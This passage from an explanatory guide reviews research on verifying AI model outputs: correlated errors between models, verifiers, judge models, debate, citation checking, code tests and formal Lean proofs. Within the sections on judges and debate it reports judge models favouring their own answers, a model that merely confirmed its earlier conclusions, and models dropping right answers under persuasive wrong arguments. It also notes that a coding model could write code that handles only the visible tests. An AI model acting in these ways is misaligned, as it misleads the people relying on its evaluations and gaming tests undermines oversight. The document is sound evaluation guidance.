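Agreement is still useful in the second case, because answers the models agree on are wrong 3.4% of the time, well below the 10% error rate of either model alone. But comparing the models misses 30 of the first model's 100 errors instead of 6. The user is unlikely to notice, because the models also disagree less often, which looks like a good sign.

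Adding reviewers does little to solve this problem. If a third model always gave the same answer as the second, its vote would provide no new information.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The 60% in the example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

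Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different developers. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because two good models will both be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong. It is harder to explain why Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, since Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. Two products with different names may therefore not provide independent checks.

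More recent models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). Any method that picks one of the models' answers, such as a majority vote, would also get those problems wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 94.8%.

Getting close to such a ceiling is also hard. In a smaller test with 15 models, the best single model scored 92.3%, and someone who always knew which model to believe would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing a model for each question, and they improved little or not at all on the best single model.

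A formula shows how quickly correlation uses up the value of a larger panel. If *k* models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families (a family is one developer's series of models) whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth

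9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and chose many items on which people had disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

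*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar pattern in a task closer to professional work, in which three models diagnosed why students had gone wrong in maths tutoring sessions. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models' kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. Someone who saw only the models' agreement with one another could easily have concluded that the diagnoses were reliable.

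### Does a different developer help?

The usual advice is to choose the second model from another family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models that judged the same claims separately. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

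p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes.

Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, then by the formula this reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If each accepts only 15% and the correlation stays at 0.36, the share is 6.8%. A more accurate second model can therefore reduce shared errors more than a more different one.

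The measured benefit was smaller still. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. A second method of reading the models' judgements reversed the order, with 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Both methods used classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and the models did no extended reasoning, so the percentages may not apply to written answers from current products.

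Users can find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers by giving both models a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one mistake. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' own yes-or-no answers, this check caught 71% to 98% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. The rate was that high partly because the models tended to say yes whatever the claim. After the researchers corrected for that tendency, the check caught 30% to 78%. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected its opposite.

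### What a verifier adds

So far, the second model has answered the question for itself. It can also act as a verifier, which reads a given answer and judges whether it is correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the benefit with the verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision of accepted answers − solver's accuracy

The solver is the model that wrote the answers, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. The gain is how much more likely an accepted answer is to be right than an unchecked one.

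Suppose a solver is right on 70 of 100 questions. Two verifiers each accept 90% of its right answers, but one accepts 40% of its wrong answers and the other accepts 80%.

| | Stricter verifier | More lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 24 |
| Precision of accepted answers | 84% | 72% |
| Verifier gain | 14 points | about 2 points |

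The lenient verifier approves almost everything, so its approval is very little evidence that an answer is right. A user who knew only that it accepts 90% of right answers might think it was a good check.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems covering logic, maths, general knowledge and specialist subjects. Their main comparison used the 21 models that developers had trained further after initial training on text. Verification helped most when the solver and verifier came from different families, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model verified its own answers. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from their own family. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own.

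This supports using a model from another family more clearly than the findings of Gorbett and colleagues do. The verifiers here read complete solutions and reasoned about them, while the models in Gorbett and colleagues' study judged short claims directly. Part of the advantage may also come from strong models checking weaker ones. A solver that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points from any verifier.

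Gains were also larger for maths and logic than for questions that depend on recalling facts. A verifier can test a proposed Sudoku solution against the rules, but to check a claim about an obscure regulation it needs much the same knowledge as the solver. A second model is therefore better at checking a memo's calculations than its factual claims, unless the user supplies the source.

All the models were open ones with at most 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the strongest current products may behave differently. A user can roughly estimate the gain for a particular pair by having the second model judge about 100 answers already known to be right or wrong, provided enough of them are wrong.

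### A second reviewer for documents

A reviewer of a professional document has to find the errors among many claims without being told where to look. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) reuses 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors, from Song's earlier study of fresh-session review. In the new study, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash also reviewed them.

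In the main comparison, each method used two reviews. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found 64 of the planted errors, or 42.7%. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85, or 56.7%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Individually, the two reviews in the mixed pair found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 found by both.

The benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. On the 29 pieces where every review succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the mixed pair's total by only two errors, to 58%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it comes from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session.

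The advantage also depended on the kind of work and the kind of error. On technical tutorials, every outside reviewer scored higher than every form of review by Claude, but on code a fresh Claude session scored highest. GPT-5.4 found 58% of wrong facts and 53% of contradictions, compared with 48% and 37% for Claude. Changing the model barely helped with omissions, of which GPT-5.4 found 21% and Claude 19%. Claude most often missed content unsuited to its intended setting, finding 13% of these errors compared with 26% for GPT-5.4.

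The outside reviewers also produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error, almost four per review, compared with about 770 that did match. Some of the unmatched findings may be real mistakes by Claude, but nobody checked them by hand. Using a keyword count, Song attributes 187 of the unmatched findings to the reviewer's own training, and most of those claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the text did not exist. A reviewer with older training data might say the same of any recent product or law. Someone who deletes everything a second model calls fictitious could remove correct material.

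This is a single-author study of one writing model and 30 Korean-language pieces. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and Song did not audit its accuracy. The main comparison used only the first run of each method, and results varied considerably between runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. Song could not check the Claude records against raw output. Song also has no record of which folder GPT-5.4 could read during its reviews, although none of GPT-5.4's findings mentioned the answer files. A partial check on an older dataset neither confirmed nor contradicted the main result.

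Still, if there is time and budget for two reviews, a strong model from another developer is a reasonable choice for the second. Choosing a weaker model just because it is different seems unwise. The second model should receive the finished work and its source documents, but not the first reviewer's findings, which could draw its attention to the same problems. The user can then combine the two lists and check each item.

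### Judge models

A judge model scores or ranks answers instead of listing their errors. A consultant might use one to choose between two drafts, or a company to grade thousands of replies to customers. The judge receives the question, the answers and usually some criteria, and returns a score, a ranking, or a yes or no for each criterion.

Models used as judges differ greatly in accuracy. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them. On 350 items where one answer was objectively better, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the better answer 96% of the time, GPT-5.4 81% and the older GPT-4o 67%. Guessing would give about 50%. A judge that did well on one task could do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at matching people's preferences between chatbot answers but 20th on those 350 items.

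Some judges also favour an answer because of its position. When each pair of answers appeared in both orders, Qwen 3 8B's choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split between first and second position, Gemini 2.5 Flash's were 12.5 points away, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were only 0.2 points away. Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both highly consistent when they judged the same items again, so repeating the request would not reveal the bias, but swapping the two answers would.

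A third bias favours the judge's own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

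Comparing how different judges ranked the same answer rules out the simplest explanation other than bias, that some models write better answers. Hiding the models' names did not prevent the bias, and revealing them made it very slightly weaker. Removing the scoring criteria hardly changed it. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the experiment shows that the judges differed but not whose ranking was medically right.

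In the same experiment, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking, but Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict. The first result is weak evidence that judges reward padding, because the studies used different tasks and measures, and longer medical answers may have been more complete.

More precise criteria do not always remove a judge's preference for its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges predict whether code would pass specific tests, which a program could then run to check the predictions. GPT-5 predicted about 97% of the test results correctly. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to have predicted a pass if it had written the code as if an unrelated model had. The misunderstanding that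 produced the faulty code could also have led GPT-5 to predict that it would pass, so the difference may not be favouritism. If so, a judge's preference for its own answers is partly another form of correlated error.

In a separate test on instructions such as "use no commas", a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. On a medical benchmark, judges' preferences shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, which could change a hospital's choice of model.

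Judges' scores can closely match an expert's when the judges grade against written criteria. *SecRespond* (2026) tests AI agents on responding to computer break-ins, and its judges use such criteria to grade the agents' work at specific checkpoints. On a sample of 60 checkpoints, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a security expert who had not seen the judges' scores. No judge gave noticeably higher scores to models from its own family. This evidence comes from one expert and one kind of task, but it suggests that a firm can use a judge for large volumes of work after comparing a sample of its scores with a specialist's.

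A model used to choose between two drafts should have written neither, and it should compare them in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, it is not a reason to prefer either draft. Even a fair comparison only shows which draft is better, and both can contain the same error, such as citing a law that has been repealed.

### Models trained to criticise

Developers can also train a model, called a verifier, to check work. They give it many answers labelled right or wrong, and it learns to predict the label of a new answer. Some verifiers learn from labels on each step of a solution, so they can indicate where the reasoning fails as well as whether the final answer is right. In principle, a trained verifier can notice errors that a model given only a general instruction to "check this" would miss.

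The main weakness of a trained checker is that it may recognise few errors unlike those in its training examples. Gorbett and colleagues trained detectors to find false claims that two models had both accepted. The detectors had an AUROC of 82% on familiar kinds of claims, but only 64% to 66% on datasets they had not seen in training (guessing would give 50%). These detectors use models' internal activity and do not write criticisms, but a trained critic could have the same weakness when it moves from, say, software to contracts.

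General training in reasoning can also affect how well a model checks answers. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after such training and found that they were more useful afterwards for verifying other model families' answers, but less useful for verifying their own. A newer version of the same model is therefore not necessarily a better reviewer of its own work.

Most professionals will use trained critics in the form of commercial products, such as contract checkers or code reviewers. A vendor's detection rate applies to the documents and errors the vendor tested. A law firm can run its own test by planting a few typical mistakes in old contracts, adding some sound contracts, and counting how many mistakes the product finds and how many correct clauses it flags.

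### Debate between models

In a debate, two or more models answer a question and read one another's arguments. They then revise their answers, or a judge chooses between them. The hope is that spotting a flaw in an argument is easier than finding the right answer. A model assigned to argue against a memo may point to a clause that the memo's author and a general reviewer both overlooked.

Debate is not a reliable way to expose a mistake that all the models make, because none of them argues the other side. It could exceed the ceiling that Chen measured only by leading a model to an answer that none of them gave at first. Otherwise, the 17 problems that all 67 models got wrong would stay wrong.

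When the models do disagree, the better argument may be for the wrong answer. In an experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, one argument for a wrong option could be enough to make a model give up its right answer. Models may also defer to earlier conclusions instead of testing them. Song describes a pilot in which a single model did the work, verified it and directed the process in separate stages. When the model could see the earlier conclusions in later stages, it merely confirmed them.

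For professional work, a debate is therefore most useful as a way to find out what two answers disagree about. Suppose two models have separately decided whether a tenant's notice was valid, and have reached opposite conclusions. The lawyer saves both memos, then gives them to one of the models in a new conversation:

> The two attached memos reach opposite conclusions about the attached lease. Do not decide which is right. List each fact, clause or legal rule on which they differ, quote both memos, and name the document that would settle the point.

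One memo might rely on clause 14, which requires notice by post, while the other relies on a later amendment that allows email. The lawyer can read both and check whether the amendment was signed. If the lawyer instead lets the models argue until they agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because by then each has read the other's case.

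## How do you check an answer against evidence outside the model?

Comparing an answer with a statute, a ledger or the result of running a program is usually the most independent check available, because such evidence doesn't depend on what a model has learned. Asking a second model is less independent, since both models can learn the same false claim from similar text. The evidence also has to come from somewhere other than a model, so the original statute or dataset is a better source than a web article about it, which can repeat another model's mistake.

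### Checking one claim at a time

A paragraph can mix true and false statements, and one citation can seem to cover all of them. The following procedure separates them:

1. Split the text into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
2. Find the source without the model's help. Search for it in a library catalogue, official register or case-law database, instead of asking the model for the passage.
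3. Confirm that the source exists and that its title, author and date match the citation.
4. Confirm that it supports the claim, including every number, date and condition.
5. Check that it is current. Legislatures amend statutes, courts overrule cases and journals retract papers.
6. Read the surrounding text for anything that reverses the claim, such as an exception in the next paragraph.

Step 2 is needed because models tend to offer a source even when none fits. In *Commit or Abstain*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from American court opinions and asked which of several holdings (the points a court decided) belonged to the cited case. In 1,670 passages, he had replaced the correct holding with one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six general-purpose models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. The models were mostly cheaper ones on low reasoning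 settings, so stronger ones may do better.

Here is the procedure applied to an invented memo with a real citation:

> Our client's former partner is threatening to sue him for defamation in Pennsylvania, where the time limit is one year. A plaintiff must identify the exact words and who said them, however hurtful the words were. *Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123, 1128–29 (Pa. Super. Ct. 2007). The partner's letter quotes no words, so any lawsuit would fail.

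The numbers in the citation mean that the case starts on page 1123 of volume 916 of a series of law reports, and that the relevant passage is on pages 1128 and 1129.

| Claim | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit is one year | Pennsylvania's current limitation statute | Supported |
| *Blackwell v. Eskin* exists | A case-law database | Yes |
| The case requires the exact words and the speaker | The full opinion | Not supported |
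| Pennsylvania law has this requirement | Procedural rules and other cases | Still open |
| The letter quotes no words | The letter | Supported |
| Any lawsuit would fail | The reasoning in the memo | Does not follow |

A defence lawyer used the case in much the same way in a 2025 court filing. *Who Checks the Citations* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that the opinion in that case contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words or the speaker. Someone who only confirmed that the case exists would have approved the citation.

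The missing support doesn't prove that the legal rule is wrong, so the fourth claim stays open until the lawyer finds another authority. The last claim fails because the partner could quote the words in the lawsuit even though the letter left them out. The lawyer should also read the sections around the time limit, because a statute may pause that limit in some circumstances.

Legal sources differ in authority as well as content. For example, a dissenting judge's opinion may state exactly what a memo claims, but it is not the law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) recommends checking a source's jurisdiction, date, court, stage of proceedings and status, as well as whether it supports the claim.

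Failing to find a source doesn't prove that a model invented it. The model may have cited a real paper with the wrong year or authors, which *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats as a separate kind of error. A dead web link may once have worked, and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, often has a copy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found archived copies for about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research tool, but for none of those from four other OpenAI models, which suggests that those models made up the addresses.

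Once the user has the source, a model can help with step 4. The request should ask about support, not relevance. Models acting as judges often disagree about the relevance of sources that are on topic but don't match the facts, as *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier* (2026) reports. A suitable request is:

> Below are a claim and the source cited for it. List every fact, number, date and condition in the claim. For each one, quote the words in the source that support it, or write "not found".

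The user can then search the source for each quotation.

### How often citations fail

Early studies mostly counted invented sources. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that in one of them, 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were completely fabricated. Recent measurements suggest that models now invent sources much less often, and that real sources that don't fully support the claim are the larger problem.

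**Legal work.** Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the results. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.2% for the best GPT-4o version of 2024, but was 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document, which leaves more to check.

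These rates don't count real cases cited for claims they don't support. No comparable rate exists for that error in ordinary legal drafting, but it is common in court matters involving AI hallucinations. Demir reports that a public tracker listed 2,203 such matters, and 933 (42%) included a real authority that didn't support the claim.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI systems could find planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs. With access to legal databases and web search, GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (63%), but 76% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 found 83% of misrepresented holdings but only 53% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

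Gaps in those databases also caused false alarms. The free database CourtListener returned nothing for 132 correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A lawyer who gets such a flag should try another database before deleting the citation.

**Research tools.** In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program matched each citation to the sentences it seemed to cover, and a model judged whether the cited page was on topic and supported the facts. The table shows four of the models.

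| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

The last column probably makes the citations look worse than they are. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover. The judge also scored each source separately, so two pages that together supported a sentence could both fail. Still, these problems don't obviously explain why Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better than GPT-5.4.

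Raising the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150 cut the share of citations that supported the facts from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of links still worked at every limit, so a long list of working links is poor evidence that a report is accurate.

**Medicine.** Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. The models received sections of clinical guidelines and had to support every claim with an exact quotation from them. A program confirmed that the quotations were real, and a model judged whether they supported every detail of the claims. That model's judgements agreed closely with those of two human reviewers on a sample of 70 cases.

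| Model | Claims with a real quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

For the last column, a model searched the guideline sections again for evidence that the original quotations had left out. Claude Opus 5's 37% therefore doesn't mean the other 63% of its claims were false. In one answer, it recommended talking to a patient about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but not the week. A doctor who saw a real quotation beside the advice could easily assume it covered the timing too.

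This was a favourable test, because the researchers had used a model to generate the questions from the guidelines. On harder biomedical research questions, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations that three models made to real papers. Only 37% fully supported the claim and 47% supported it in part. The remaining 16% were to the wrong paper, although that share was 11% with a second judge model.

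These figures don't support a ranking of the three fields. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that even the studies of legal AI measure different tasks. The medical studies also count partial support separately, while the web study doesn't. But in each of the medical and web studies, far more citations existed than supported the claims they were cited for.

### Numbers

A number in a model's answer often appears in no source, because the model calculated it. Suppose a model reads a company's 1,200 invoices and reports annual sales of €4.6 million: €2.0 million in the north, €1.5 million in the south and €1.1 million in the east. An analyst can check these figures in three ways.

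An order-of-magnitude check is the quickest. If a sample of invoices averages about €3,500, total sales should be roughly

1,200 × €3,500 = €4.2 million

A rough check would expose a misplaced decimal point that turned €4.6 million into €46 million, but it can't show whether €4.6 million is exactly right.

Reconciliation means checking that figures which should agree do agree. The three regions add up to €4.6 million, so the answer is internally consistent. But if the model had counted some invoices twice, both the regional figures and the total would be too high, and they would still match. Comparing the total with one from outside the answer, such as sales in the company's audited accounts, is more informative.

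The most demanding check is to recompute the figure from original data by a different route. Suppose the bank records show that customers paid €4.1 million during the year, and that the amount they owed rose from €0.6 million to €0.8 million. Ignoring tax and bad debts, sales were

€4.1 million + (€0.8 million − €0.6 million) = €4.3 million

The €0.3 million gap gives the analyst a reason to look for duplicate invoices. Rerunning the model's formula would have produced €4.6 million again. The two methods should also use separate data where possible, because a month missing from the invoice file would affect every calculation that uses it.

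Software can check some calculations. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, connected three open models to a computer algebra system, a program that evaluates mathematical expressions. Whenever a model wrote an equation whose two sides didn't match, the system flagged the mismatch and the model continued from there. On 2,700 maths problems, this raised accuracy by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

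The gains were limited partly because the system checked each equation without reference to the original question, so it couldn't detect when a model had misread the problem or calculated correctly from a wrong premise. Similarly, a spreadsheet will multiply a price by last year's tax rate without showing an error, so the user has to look up the current rate separately.

### Code

For code, the usual outside evidence is a test, which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. The correct result should come from the requirement, which describes what the program is supposed to do, and not from the program itself.

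Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders of €100 or more, and a model writes a program that gives free delivery on orders above €100. Someone who reads the program and bases the tests on it may try €99 and €101, and both will pass. A tester who starts from the requirement will also try exactly €100, and that test will fail.

A model can write useful tests, but it should do so in a new conversation that contains the requirement and not the code. Otherwise, a misunderstanding in the code can carry over into the tests. It also helps to hide a few tests from the model that writes the code, because it could write code that handles the visible examples and little else. Somebody must then run the tests, since a model's prediction that they will pass can be wrong.

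Tests can't show that the requirement is right. Suppose the shop meant €100 after discounts, but nobody wrote that down. The program uses the price before discounts, every test passes, and the shop pays for delivery on orders that bring in €85. The best way to find such a mistake is to ask the shop's manager about a specific case: "If a customer orders goods for €105 and uses a €20 voucher, who pays for delivery?"

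### Formal proofs

Some reasoning is precise enough for a computer to check every step. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs. Its kernel checks proofs and accepts one only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from results already proved. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody chose, a proof can cover infinitely many cases. If the kernel works correctly, an accepted proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms.

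On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every point where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers.

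The proof has 17 million lines, far too many for a person to check by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported this.
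3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it.

Using several checkers matters because a kernel is a program and can contain bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that AI agents are very effective at finding these bugs. He published two accounts of kernel bugs in August 2026. Two of the newer checkers come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is consistent.

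A proof could also rest on an extra assumption hidden in the code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) each confirmed that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The first of the four grounds still needs human judgement, because the kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. A simple example appears in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and one natural way of writing it in Lean is

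aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n ≥ 3

But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as properly written. Nobody could prove it, so people would eventually notice the mistake. A mistake that made the statement true but weaker than intended would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

A valid proof can also establish less than a reader assumes. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 mathematical results in October 2026. Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper.

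The amount a person has to read varies greatly from proof to proof. The statements in Alpöge's release, which also cover a generalised form of the hypothesis, take up a little over twenty lines, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*. For a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the theorem's 26 exceptional cases.

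Few professional arguments are precise enough to formalise, but some in engineering are. An engineer might prove that a control program never opens two valves at the same time, and a proof checker can confirm this for every possible sequence of inputs. Someone who knows the plant still has to decide whether having both valves open at once is the actual danger.

### Combining fixed rules with a model

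Most professional documents mix items that a simple rule can check with sentences that need interpretation. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that handles the two separately. The system helps a German expert witness write reports on damaged medical devices.

Before the model writes, the system uses fixed rules to check that the expert has entered the required information. After the model writes a section, the system uses other fixed rules to compare the dates, numbers and identifiers in that section with the expert's notes. It treats 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date but flags a serial number that differs by one character.

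For ordinary sentences, the system uses a model that turns text into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. It combines this with measures of shared words to judge whether each sentence has a match in the notes. It also looks for information in the notes that is missing from the report.

The researchers ran 100 tests of each component, using planted errors and deliberate omissions:

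| What the system checked | Invented content found | Missing content found |
|---|---|---|
| Required information, before writing | – | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Full statements | 72% | 65% |

Even the fixed rules missed 17% of the invented dates, numbers and identifiers. A rule gives a definite result once it recognises an item, but it can miss one in an unusual format. Sentences are harder to check because a false one can be very similar to a true one. "The pump failed after the fall" and "The pump failed before the fall" differ by one word but could lead an insurer to opposite conclusions.

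The detection rates also don't show how many correct statements the system would flag. In a small trial, the expert wrote three reports with the system and three without it. Total working time fell by 30% with the system, but the final review took twice as long. The trial involved only one expert and a small model running on a local computer, so the time savings may not carry over to other offices. The division of labour is easier to copy. For example, a law firm could use a script to check every date, amount and party name in a draft against the case file, then have a model and a lawyer examine the rest.

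### Omissions

All these checks work best on what the answer contains. To find what is missing, the user needs a separate idea of what the answer should include.

A reader can list the issues an answer must cover before reading it. For a lease summary, the list might include the rent, term, deposit, repairs, renewal, subletting, and each party's right to end the lease. The reader then marks each item as covered, deliberately left out, or missing. A summary that omits the landlord's right to end the lease on 30 days' notice would fail on the last item.

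The list should come first because a well-organised answer can make its own headings seem complete. Good starting points are a professional checklist, the legal elements of a claim, or the file from a similar project. A model can suggest additions in a new conversation, as long as it doesn't see the answer:

> What should a tenant's summary of a commercial lease cover? List the issues that would matter most if the summary left them out.

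When a summary has a source document, such as a lease, the reader can also start from the source and check whether each important clause appears in the summary. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) applies a similar idea to summaries of witness testimony, using a set of facts to identify omissions as well as unsupported claims.

Neither method will find an issue that is missing from both the list and the documents. If the landlord and tenant signed an amendment last year and nobody supplied it, the summary can match the lease and still be wrong. The list should therefore include a question about missing documents, such as whether the parties have changed the lease since signing it.

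### Forecasts and judgement

A user can check the facts behind a model's forecast before the outcome is known. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance that a supplier will deliver the next order on time. The delivery records may show that only 14 of the last 20 orders, or 70%, arrived on time. There should then be a specific reason for the higher estimate, such as a new warehouse, and the user can check whether that warehouse exists and is open.

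The user should also write down exactly what would count as success, and by what date. One late delivery wouldn't prove a 90% forecast wrong, but over several dozen forecasts a firm can calculate a Brier score and compare it with the score from using the supplier's past record as the forecast.

Recommendations also depend on facts and calculations. Suppose a memo recommends a lawsuit that would cost €40,000 and recover €50,000 if it succeeds. If the client can't recover the legal costs, the lawsuit breaks even when the chance of winning is

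40,000 / 50,000 = 80%

The lawyer can check both amounts and look at how similar cases ended. If nothing supports a chance above 80%, the recommendation makes no financial sense. The client may still want to sue to protect a reputation or deter others, and no outside source can establish how much that is worth.

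## How well do people catch a model's errors, and what helps them?

Nearly every check ends with a person deciding whether to accept the answer, and they can accept a wrong one even when evidence against it is readily available. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

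Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls commission and omission. A lawyer makes an error of commission by filing a citation that a model invented, and an error of omission by overlooking a missing clause because the model's review didn't mention it.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a model takes one minute to write a memo containing 30 factual claims, and a careful reader needs four minutes to check each one, or two hours in total. If 28 of the claims are right, nearly all of that checking leads to no corrections, and a reader who has confirmed the first 15 will be tempted to skim the rest.

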